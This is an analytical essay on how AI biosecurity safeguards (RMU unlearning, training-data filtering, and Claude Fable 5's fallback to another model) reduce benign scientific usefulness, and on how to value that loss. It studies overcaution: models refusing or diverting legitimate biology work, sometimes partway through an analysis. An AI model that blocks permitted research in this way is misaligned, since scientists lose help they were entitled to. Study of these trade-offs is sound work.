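L_forget is the average squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and a fixed random vector. Reducing it replaces useful activations with large, meaningless ones that later layers can't use. L_retain is the average squared distance between the new model's activations on harmless text and the original model's, so reducing it preserves how the model handles that text. The weight α sets how much L_retain counts relative to L_forget.

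Li and colleagues set α at 350 for one model, 1,200 for another and 1,600 for a third. α balances two distances between lists of numbers, so it isn't an exchange rate between harm and benefit, although it looks like one. The team tried many settings and judged the results by scores on WMDP and MMLU, which didn't require them to estimate what a point on either test was worth.

The retain set determines which harmless knowledge the training protects. The team had collected general biology papers for it, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, since similar text could reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. So they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. This left harmless virology with no particular protection, and the scores reflect that.

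| Test (% correct, before → after) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

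After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr and Yi scored no better on virology than random guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "unlearns too much". RMU still did much better than the three earlier methods they tried on Zephyr, which lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points and removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

Removing knowledge also damages neighbouring subjects outside biology. When the team made Zephyr forget international and professional law, its score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.6% to 54.5%. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests that this happens because a model stores related knowledge in overlapping parts of its activations, and RMU disturbs them regardless of what each part represents. The paper proposes disturbing only selected features instead.

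The hazard test, WMDP, also reflects a judgement about benefits. It includes questions on viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells and are important in gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledged the medical value of this research but believed that wide public access to information about it was unlikely to be of much value. A model that loses its knowledge of viral vectors therefore gets a better result on the test, even if it is no longer useful to a gene therapist. The team suggested giving approved users the original model, which would reduce that loss, but did not measure what everyone else would lose.

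"The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning" compares Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP with its accuracy on 122 biology questions that were withheld as too sensitive. The two were close both before and after unlearning, so WMDP is a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge of the same kind. The paper reports no comparable check that MMLU is a good proxy for a model's usefulness to researchers.

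### What an average conceals

MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, of which only 166 are on virology. If a subject supplies a share w of the questions and its score falls by d points, the total falls by w·d points. A 25-point fall in virology therefore lowers the total by

(166 / 14,000) × 25 ≈ 0.3 points.

Zephyr's virology score fell by 26.5 points, which accounts for about a third of the one point it lost overall on MMLU. A developer willing to lose one point on MMLU could therefore remove all of the model's knowledge of virology and still have most of that point left to lose.

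A loss of 0.3 points would also be hard to distinguish from chance, because the standard error of a score based on 14,000 questions is about 0.4 points at Zephyr's level of accuracy. The virology score is better for this purpose, but its standard error is about 4 points, so it can show a collapse but may not show a modest decline.

Some researchers measure retention on fewer subjects. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), for example, tests forgetting on all 1,273 WMDP biology questions and retention on a subset of MMLU. Using fewer subjects makes the result more sensitive to losses in those subjects, but it cannot detect losses in the subjects left out.

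### Filtering the training data

A clean test of filtering compares two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, but commercial developers rarely train such a pair. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did so in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

The researchers first had an AI model extract technical terms from the papers in WMDP's forget set, which gave them a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, or about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it classified as safe, so only about 5% were removed. All the models trained on the same amount of text.

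| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

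The filters removed much of the hazardous knowledge with little apparent loss of general ability. Averaged over the four general tests, the model with the weak filter scored about two points higher than the unfiltered one. Nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a story. Removing virology papers seems unlikely to help with that, so the gain is more likely an accident of training. If so, a developer shouldn't give much weight to a difference of a point or two in the general average, in either direction.

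O'Brien and colleagues also tested biology separately, using MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP. This is understandable, since a lower virology score could mean either that the filter worked or that it removed too much. But they also excluded both subjects from their test of knowledge outside biology, so neither of these two scores covers virology. Their finding of no loss in "unrelated capabilities" therefore doesn't extend to virology, which RMU had damaged so badly.

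The blocklist gives some idea of what a virologist might lose. A random sample of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells", "microcephaly", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics". A paper on how long a vaccine protects people could easily contain two of these. In tests, only 44% to 58% of the documents the blocklist flagged were about the hazard. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little.

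In the actual training data, the share of harmless documents was probably even higher. The team also built a much weaker filter, which removed a flagged document only if the classifier gave it a hazard score above 0.5. This filter removed 0.94% of the documents in the main training stage, compared with 8.42% for the strong filter. Roughly nine in ten of the documents the strong filter removed would therefore have passed the weaker one. The classifier will have made mistakes, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

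Multiple-choice tests can also hide a loss of knowledge when their answers are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so they dropped the easily guessed questions. If benign biology tests have similar flaws, a model could lose knowledge and still keep much of its score by guessing well.

The scores may overstate the loss for researchers who have the right papers. The filtered models did well on hazard-related questions when the relevant passage came with the question. A developer could therefore give trusted users a database of the removed documents, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. That would help a virologist who needs a fact from a known paper, but it might help much less when the difficulty is knowing which of a thousand papers matters. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations after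 training much as RMU does, also stopped the models from using the supplied passages, so it would take this remedy away from honest users too.

These results come from models that score about 45% on MMLU and are too weak for scientists to consult about experiments. A frontier model may help research by combining facts from thousands of virology papers. Tests on a small model that never had this ability can't measure how much help researchers would lose if those papers were removed.

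### Filtering in protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of text. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. Some developers leave viruses out of the training data. ESM3-open's data excluded a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2's excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that Hayes and colleagues found excluding viral proteins made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse for other proteins.

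Maiwald and colleagues examined this more systematically by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with filters that ranged from removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. To test predictions about mutations, they calculated the correlation between each model's ranking of mutations and the ranking from laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and a score of 0 means the model's ranking has no predictive value.

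Removing all viral proteins lowered the largest model's score by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins, but barely changed it across 186 sets on other proteins. The loss on viral proteins grew with model size. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved the viral score by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it, while the non-viral score improved by about 0.23 either way. A developer who tests a filter on a small model may therefore underestimate both the protection it would provide and the research it would hinder in a large one.

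Few safeguards separate two subjects so cleanly. But the study counts any drop in performance on viral proteins as a success, even though the filter weakens an ability that vaccine designers need to predict which mutations a virus can tolerate. None of the study's tests separates beneficial work on viruses from dangerous work, and such a test would be difficult to write.

The average over viral proteins also obscures large differences. The largest model's score fell by 0.342 over six sets of measurements for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 over nine sets for the influenza family. In the test of predicting hidden amino acids, most of the lost performance was on proteins from human-infecting viruses that Maiwald and colleagues do not class as pathogens of concern. On this evidence, the filter would considerably hinder an HIV researcher but do little to stop someone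 from engineering influenza.

A laboratory with the missing sequences and some technical skill can restore most of the lost performance by training the model further. Removing the sequences therefore hinders well-equipped virologists less in the long run, but it also gives less protection.

### What the tests of Claude Fable 5 compared

Evaluators can also compare scores with and without a provider's filter. Several did so after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when the model passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, reported results from Vals AI, a company that tests models. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond by one count and 55.56% by another. The difference moved it from second place to 94th.

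Both scores are for Fable, but the higher one includes answers from Opus 4.8 to questions that Fable refused, while the lower one counts every refusal as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the company used Opus as a fallback because refusals were so common, especially on biology and computer security. The gap of about 38 points is roughly the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus got right.

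Working out how much the filter lowers either score requires the score Fable would have had without it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives Anthropic's figure of 94% and notes that the company considers the test saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks to tell apart. If the figures are comparable, a user lost less than one point with fallback and about 38 without it. But a saturated test consists largely of questions that the weaker model can also answer, where fallback reduces performance least. This makes it a poor measure of the loss on hard research problems, where the two models differ most.

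As with MMLU, the loss in particular areas barely showed in the overall score. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on the company's general index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions, and published only the blended scores.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a September example in which fallback recovered much of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of computing tasks, the newer model scored 85.02% with fallback and 79.03% when any task that used fallback counted as a failure. Fallback occurred in 23 of 267 tasks. The six-point difference equals 16 tasks, so the fallback models helped complete 16 of the 23.

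Long projects suffered more. Agents' Last Exam tests how well AI agents do professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund it. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the answers, so anyone who read only those would have credited Fable with both models' work.

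| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Fable 5 completed by itself | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Those diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | – | – |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% | – |

The diverted tasks may have been harder, in which case the fall from 22.8% to 17.6% would not all be due to the filter. GPT-5.5's results allow a rough check, because Anthropic's filter never affected that model. It did about equally well on the tasks that Fable completed alone and on the whole set, so the diverted tasks were probably about as hard as the rest. Fallback therefore seems to have lowered Fable's pass rate on the tasks it affected by around five points, losing nearly a quarter of its successes there. The figures aren't fully consistent. If 35% of tasks had been diverted, the overall pass rate would be about 21%, so the evaluators may have counted refused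 and diverted tasks differently.

A company can also make earlier scores obsolete by changing its safeguards. Mercor, which runs its own benchmarks, tested Fable 5 again after Anthropic re-released it with added safeguards. The model's score fell from 69.7% to 50.3% on software tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a system's records, but by only two points on tasks that involve connecting systems. Its score hardly changed on a separate benchmark of office work, so testing only office work would have missed the larger drop.

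### Closer proxies for research

Developers could begin by reporting scores for fields close to the hazard, such as virology, immunology and vaccine development, instead of averaging or excluding them. MMLU has too few questions for this. If the scores before and after removal vary independently, a test needs about 800 questions for a five-point drop to be twice its standard error, nearly five times as many as MMLU has on virology.

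Experts could help clarify what a fall in the virology score means by rating each question separately for its value to research and its value to an attacker. Adding more questions wouldn't settle this. With both ratings, a developer could see whether a filter mainly removes knowledge useful to attackers or knowledge useful to everyone else. Both ratings might be high for something like viral vectors, but the disagreement would at least be visible.

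Research tasks are a better proxy than exam questions. LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024, tests models on interpreting figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. It is still mostly multiple choice and would have the same averaging problem if few of its questions touched on viruses. Tasks in which a model analyses real data can reveal losses that short questions miss. LatchBio found that on most of its biology benchmarks, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had already run four commands. LatchBio was reporting on its own benchmarks, but a test without files can't detect a filter that reacts to the data in a file.

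Experts could also weight the questions by how much research depends on them. If wᵢ is the weight of field i and dᵢ is the fall in its score, the weighted loss is

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

MMLU in effect gives virology a weight of 1.2%. If experts decided that virology accounts for 20% of a model's value to biomedical research, Zephyr's 26.5-point drop in virology would add 5.3 points to the measured loss instead of 0.3. Virologists would benefit from a high weight, so a developer should ask people from several fields and publish the range of their answers.

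Even with good weights, equal falls in a score may not mean equal losses to research. Zephyr's score on introductory virology questions fell from 52% to 26%, but a virologist probably would not have relied on it even at 52%, so the fall may not have affected that person's work. A smaller fall in a better model could matter far more, because errors compound over a long task, just as refusals do. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step analysis correctly 36% of the time. At 85% per step, that drops to 4%.

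## From time saved to research value

Nobody can weigh a refusal rate or a drop in a test score directly against a number of deaths. Hours of work are easier to convert into money, so some analysts value an AI model's help by the time it saves. For research, this method assumes that the model's answer saves a researcher time, that the researcher uses the time to do more research, that the extra research produces a finding, and that the finding benefits people. Of these steps, the time saved is measured best and the benefit to people worst. Most of the evidence comes from software, because programmers' tools record every change they make, and this evidence may not apply to laboratory science.

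### Hours saved

The largest set of estimates from real use comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). The company had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. On average, Claude estimated that a task would have taken 1.4 hours and cost about $55 in wages without AI, and that AI cut the time by 80%. Savings ranged from about 20% for checking diagnostic images to 95% for compiling information from reports. A provider could adapt this method to blocked requests. At the average figures, the user would lose 1.1 hours, or $44 in wages, with each refusal.

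Anthropic checked only part of the estimate. Claude estimated the durations of 1,000 software tasks from their titles and descriptions. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true durations, compared with 0.50 for the programmers' own estimates. This gives some support to Claude's estimates of how long work takes without AI, but the check did not cover the time people spend with AI. For example, Claude cannot see a user spend an hour checking the answer after closing the chat. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cut its productivity forecasts roughly in half after examining how often Claude succeeded at its tasks.

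Users are not reliable judges of the time they save either. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

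The trial used models from early 2025, and its participants knew their projects unusually well. But a virologist asking about their own specialty is in a similar position. If scientists misjudge their time as these programmers did, a survey of how many hours they lost to refusals could even report a loss when refusals had saved them time.

METR began another trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the earlier trial. AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but the margin of error for each figure included a slowdown of up to 9%. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Many programmers declined to join because they would have to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150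 to $50 an hour. A trial of a biology filter could run into the same problem, because the scientists who most need the blocked help have the most reason to refuse to join the filtered group. The trial would then underestimate how much research the filter prevents.

Even an accurate count of hours can overstate the benefit. Suppose a biologist uses AI to build in one hour an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken ten. The biologist has saved nine hours only if the chart was worth building by hand. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the programmers had misjudged their speed, reported smaller gains in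 value than any other group. Their estimates may have been more accurate, or they may have overcorrected.

None of these studies measured how much time biologists save. The main randomised evidence on laboratory work comes from a trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested novices and found little or no gain.

### From activity to finished work

Software also offers the best evidence on whether people who work faster finish more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools. They matched each one with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

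| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Excluding AI agents that work on their own, commits rose by 140% but releases by only 30%. The usual summary slightly overstates this gap by comparing the 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which includes those agents. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate the agents' effect on releases, since the agents cannot release software directly. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them.

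Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. A simplified version with a single stage shows how much this matters. Let X be the work that AI speeds up and H the human work that it does not, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. Finished output is then

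Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling X raises Y by 21%, and no increase in X can raise Y by more than 26%, but halving X lowers Y by 39%. If bench experiments limit a laboratory's progress, faster data analysis adds little. However, if a filter stops the analysis altogether, analysis can become the new bottleneck, and the laboratory may then lose much more progress than the hours saved would suggest.

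Assumptions about bottlenecks can greatly change the answer. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents must therefore have at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. The programmers in the GitHub study wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software, so Kwa's conclusion depends heavily on the condition about quality and conciseness.

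The nearest equivalent to a release in science is a paper. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a program to detect AI-assisted writing in the abstracts of about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Scientists' output rose 36% to 60% relative to similar scientists after their first AI-assisted abstract, depending on the archive, with a 53% increase in the main biology archive.

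Economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that part of this rise comes from how the study dated adoption. By definition, a scientist has no flagged papers in the month before their first one, so they are more likely to have posted nothing that month. Output will therefore seem to rise afterwards even if the program flags papers at random. If it flags a share p of papers, the apparent rise is 1/(1 − p) − 1, or about 17% at the study's rate of 14.7%.

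Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the problem is real but replied that it is too small to explain the whole increase. Using methods that avoid it, they found increases of between about 7%, which they consider a lower bound, and 25%. They do not claim that AI caused these increases, since productive or ambitious scientists may have adopted it sooner. The gains were also largest among scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing English. These figures are therefore a poor guide to what a virologist loses when a model won't discuss an experiment.

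More papers need not mean proportionately more knowledge. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of passing peer review in papers written without AI, but a lower chance in AI-assisted papers. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why saved time may not go into better work. If AI cuts the time a scientist needs to write a paper from four weeks to two, spending an extra two weeks refining it means giving up a whole additional paper instead of half of one. This gives the scientist a reason to refine each paper less. The model is only theoretical, but it undermines the common assumption that people will spend the time AI saves on deeper thought.

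### From more work to findings

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has disowned a study that seemed to measure AI's effect on discovery directly. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student, posted the paper in November 2024. It described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data*, the paper reported that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. The press covered it widely, and economists cited it. Six months later, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and wanted the paper withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent economists whom the paper had acknowledged, said that nobody should rely on its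 findings.

The paper's figures were easy to believe because they fell at each step from discovery to product, much as the gains in software did. An analyst who had used the 44% to value lost research would now have to remove that step, since the withdrawal leaves the effect unknown rather than showing that it is zero. The paper had not yet been peer-reviewed, and readers could not examine the company's records. Outsiders can't examine the conversations behind Anthropic's time estimates either. There is no sign of misconduct in Anthropic's case, but a valuation should not rest entirely on a figure that only its producer can check.

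AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, provides better evidence. In July 2021 it gave scientists hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost overnight. Working out one structure by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. At $100,000 each, 200,000 structures would count as $20 billion of laboratory work saved. But *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that scientists kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before and used the predictions mostly as a starting point. Nearly all of the $20 billion is therefore the cost of work that nobody would have done even without AlphaFold2.

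The real benefit was in research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold2, for which its predictions were new information. These made up 92% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in the database that Hill and Stein used. They found that papers on these proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on proteins with known structures, and *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (NBER, 2026) reports that the gap had passed 35% by 2024. Some of that gap may be research that moved from the solved proteins to the unsolved ones instead of new research. Early-stage drug experiments on the unsolved proteins did not increase over three years, although the data are noisy. Hill and Stein think that biologists must first learn what these proteins do in disease, so the drugs may still come.

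Studies of people who use a tool tend to report larger benefits. Google DeepMind (2025) cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab in which researchers who used AlphaFold2 submitted over 40% more novel structures. The overall total could still stay flat, for instance if the most productive laboratories were the first to adopt AlphaFold2. The result also depends on whether the analysis measures papers or researchers. According to the same analysis, papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers themselves saw no such increase (Innovation Growth Lab, 2025).

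### Benefits to patients, pupils and the public

In medicine, a Swedish trial measured both time saved and harm to patients. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and decided which X-rays needed a second reader. AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. To check for harm, the researchers counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, many of which screening had missed. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. The trial did not measure deaths, or what the radiologists did with the hours they saved. The software is a specialised image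 reader that a biology filter would not affect, so the trial is more useful as a model for testing chatbots in medicine than for estimating how much benefit is lost when they refuse requests.

AI help can improve students' immediate results but leave them learning less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils maths practice with an ordinary AI chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those without AI. Counting solved problems or saved hours would have recorded the ordinary chatbot's harm as a benefit. A biology student who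 gets a refusal from an AI might likewise learn more by working out the answer, though a student with no textbook or teacher might learn nothing.

Biodefence has measurable outcomes, such as the number of vaccine or drug candidates, the time from the first infection to the detection of an outbreak, and the time from detection to a vaccine. For Covid-19, 326 days passed between the release of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine, and the international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to reduce this to 100 days. No one appears to have published an estimate of how many candidates language models have added or how many days they have saved, or of how many candidates and days have been lost because of their safeguards.

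Candidates are easier to count than detection time but probably more misleading. A model can propose thousands of epitopes in an afternoon, just as it can write 17 times as much code, but most of the epitopes will fail. Detection time is more clearly connected to health. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak ten days earlier means starting the response with a quarter as many people infected. Real outbreaks are too few and too varied to show how a filter affects detection time. But a health agency could give teams the same simulated outbreak, some with a filtered model and some with an unfiltered one, and compare how long they take to detect it.

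### A worked valuation

With so many links missing, an analyst who wants a total has to guess some of the values. Suppose a provider blocks 100,000 requests from biologists in a year. The forgone benefit is

V = N·s·h·m·k·v,

where N is the number of blocked requests and the other terms are the steps in the table, in order. All the values are invented, but the studies above make most of them plausible.

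| Step | Low | High | Total so far, low | Total so far, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that would have helped legitimate research (s) | 30% | 90% | 30,000 answers | 90,000 answers |
| Hours saved per answer (h) | 0.2 | 2 | 6,000 hours | 180,000 hours |
| Share of those hours not recovered elsewhere (m) | 20% | 80% | 1,200 hours | 144,000 hours |
| Share that would have become extra research (k) | 25% | 100% | 300 hours | 144,000 hours |
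| Value of an hour of research (v) | $50 | $500 | $15,000 | $72 million |

The low value of k is close to the ratio of extra releases to extra commits in software. Valuing an hour at $50 roughly matches the wage, while $500 assumes that research returns ten times its cost. Each range spans a factor of ten or less, but together they put the loss per blocked request between 15 cents and $720, a factor of 4,800. In the earlier worked example, answering a request did an expected $100 of harm, so this range is consistent with either blocking or answering it.

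All the low values are unlikely to be right at once. If the errors are independent, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the widths combine as

log R = √(Σ(log rᵢ)²),

where rᵢ is the high value of a step divided by its low value and R is the same ratio for the total. (This also assumes a bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale.) R is then about 52, and the range runs from roughly $140,000 to $7.5 million. The middle value is about $1 million and the average about $2.1 million, or $21 per blocked request. But the errors are probably not independent. A question that would have saved a scientist weeks is likely to be one that no other tool can answer, and perhaps one on which more depends. The true range is therefore wider than a factor of 52.

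The formula also shows which measurements would help most. If experts could establish exactly which refusals were wrong, s would have no uncertainty, but R would only fall from 52 to about 45. Knowing the hours saved per answer would reduce R to about 25. Trials that measure biologists' time would therefore narrow this estimate much more than better benchmarks for over-refusal.

The table omits two possibilities. If biologists resemble the programmers in METR's first trial, h could be negative, meaning the refusals would have saved them time. The loss could also be larger: the earlier example of a one-in-ten-million chance per request of a $1 billion discovery would add an expected $10 million, more than the top of the narrower range. Counting hours would miss the value of such a discovery, because a scientist may spend no longer on it than on work that leads nowhere.

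### Other ways to value the loss

A provider could avoid most of the chain by asking scientists what they would pay to have a filter lifted. A researcher who can get the same help from DeepSeek would offer very little, so the answer already allows for substitutes. In its survey, METR found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because Claude estimated the salaries and some people offered more than they earned. It suggests actually taking the tools away from some participants, and also asking employers, since they receive most of the value of their staff's work. Neither change would account for the benefit to patients. The chemists who developed captopril, for example, would not have offered as much as the drug has been worth to people with high blood pressure.

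Returns to research spending include benefits to others. The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers imagine that all research stops for one year. If research costs 2.7% of national income and produces growth of 1.8% a year, the country saves 2.7% once but is 1.8% poorer in every later year. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss is worth 1.8% / 5% = 36% of a year's income, so each dollar of research returns about $13. Jones and Summers lower this figure to allow for delays and for the investment that new ideas require, and raise it for health gains that national income leaves out. Their method gives an average for all research, but a filter removes particular hours from particular fields. Multiplying the cost of those hours by 13 assumes that they are as productive as the average, which an analyst would need to check.

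Health-adjusted life years count years of life, with a year in poor health counting as less than one. They suit this problem better than money in two respects. They can measure both the harm to patients a safeguard fails to help and the benefit to people it protects from an attack, and they give a Nigerian patient the same weight as an American one, whereas wages and willingness to pay undervalue research on diseases of the poor. Nigeria has recorded about 0.9 deaths from Lassa fever a day in 2026. If a vaccine would prevent half of them, and each death means the loss of 40 healthy years, every day of delay loses about 18 healthy years. This calculation doesn't require wages or hours, but someone still has to estimate whether the refusals that the Lassa researcher met could delay a vaccine by a month, a day or not at all.

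## The argument that safeguards become too strict

Critics of AI safeguards make much the same argument as critics of slow drug approval. It has four premises:

1. A catastrophe that investigators traced to a model would ruin the model's developer.
2. Nobody traces a lost discovery to the refusal that prevented it.
3. The company's staff, and the officials who oversee them, therefore prefer wrong restrictions to wrong permissions.
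4. Nothing corrects this preference.

If all of this is true, safeguards will become stricter than the public interest requires and stay that way. Claude Fable 5's biology filter is a good test, because Anthropic announced the main changes to the filter and users complained about it publicly.

### What a developer stands to lose

Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, and that bad actors could use the models to develop weapons. Companies list risks at length in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic knows about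 the danger, but not how much the danger affects a decision about a filter.

Fear of ruin doesn't by itself make a company too strict, since the public would also suffer from a catastrophe. The company is too strict if it bears a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Let L be the company's loss if someone traces an attack to its model, t the probability of that happening, and g what the company gains by answering a legitimate request. With p and u as before, a company that considers only its own interests restricts when

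p·u·t·L > (1 − p)·g.

Restriction serves the public interest when p·u·H > (1 − p)·b. The company is therefore more inclined to restrict than it should be when t·L/H > g/b.

In the earlier worked example, a $1 trillion attack meant an expected harm of $100 per request. Suppose investigators would trace half of all attacks, and a traced attack would cost the company $500 billion, about half of what CBS News says investors may think the company is worth. The company's own expected loss is then $25 per request. If an answer is worth $150 to the world but earns the company $1, answering would do more good than harm. The company will still block it, because it bears a quarter of the expected harm and receives less than 1% of the benefit.

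The $1 figure is the weakest assumption, because a customer who leaves costs the company more than the revenue from one request. If one refused researcher in ten cancelled a subscription worth $300, each refusal would cost the company $30 on average, and it would do better to answer. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the people a filter hurts can cost the company enough money to change its decision.

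### From launch to the August update

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and the new model was better at real scientific work. It admitted that the new filters were stricter than ideal but said more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8. Like the refusal rates on real traffic, that figure covered every user, so the fallback rate among biologists could still have been very high.

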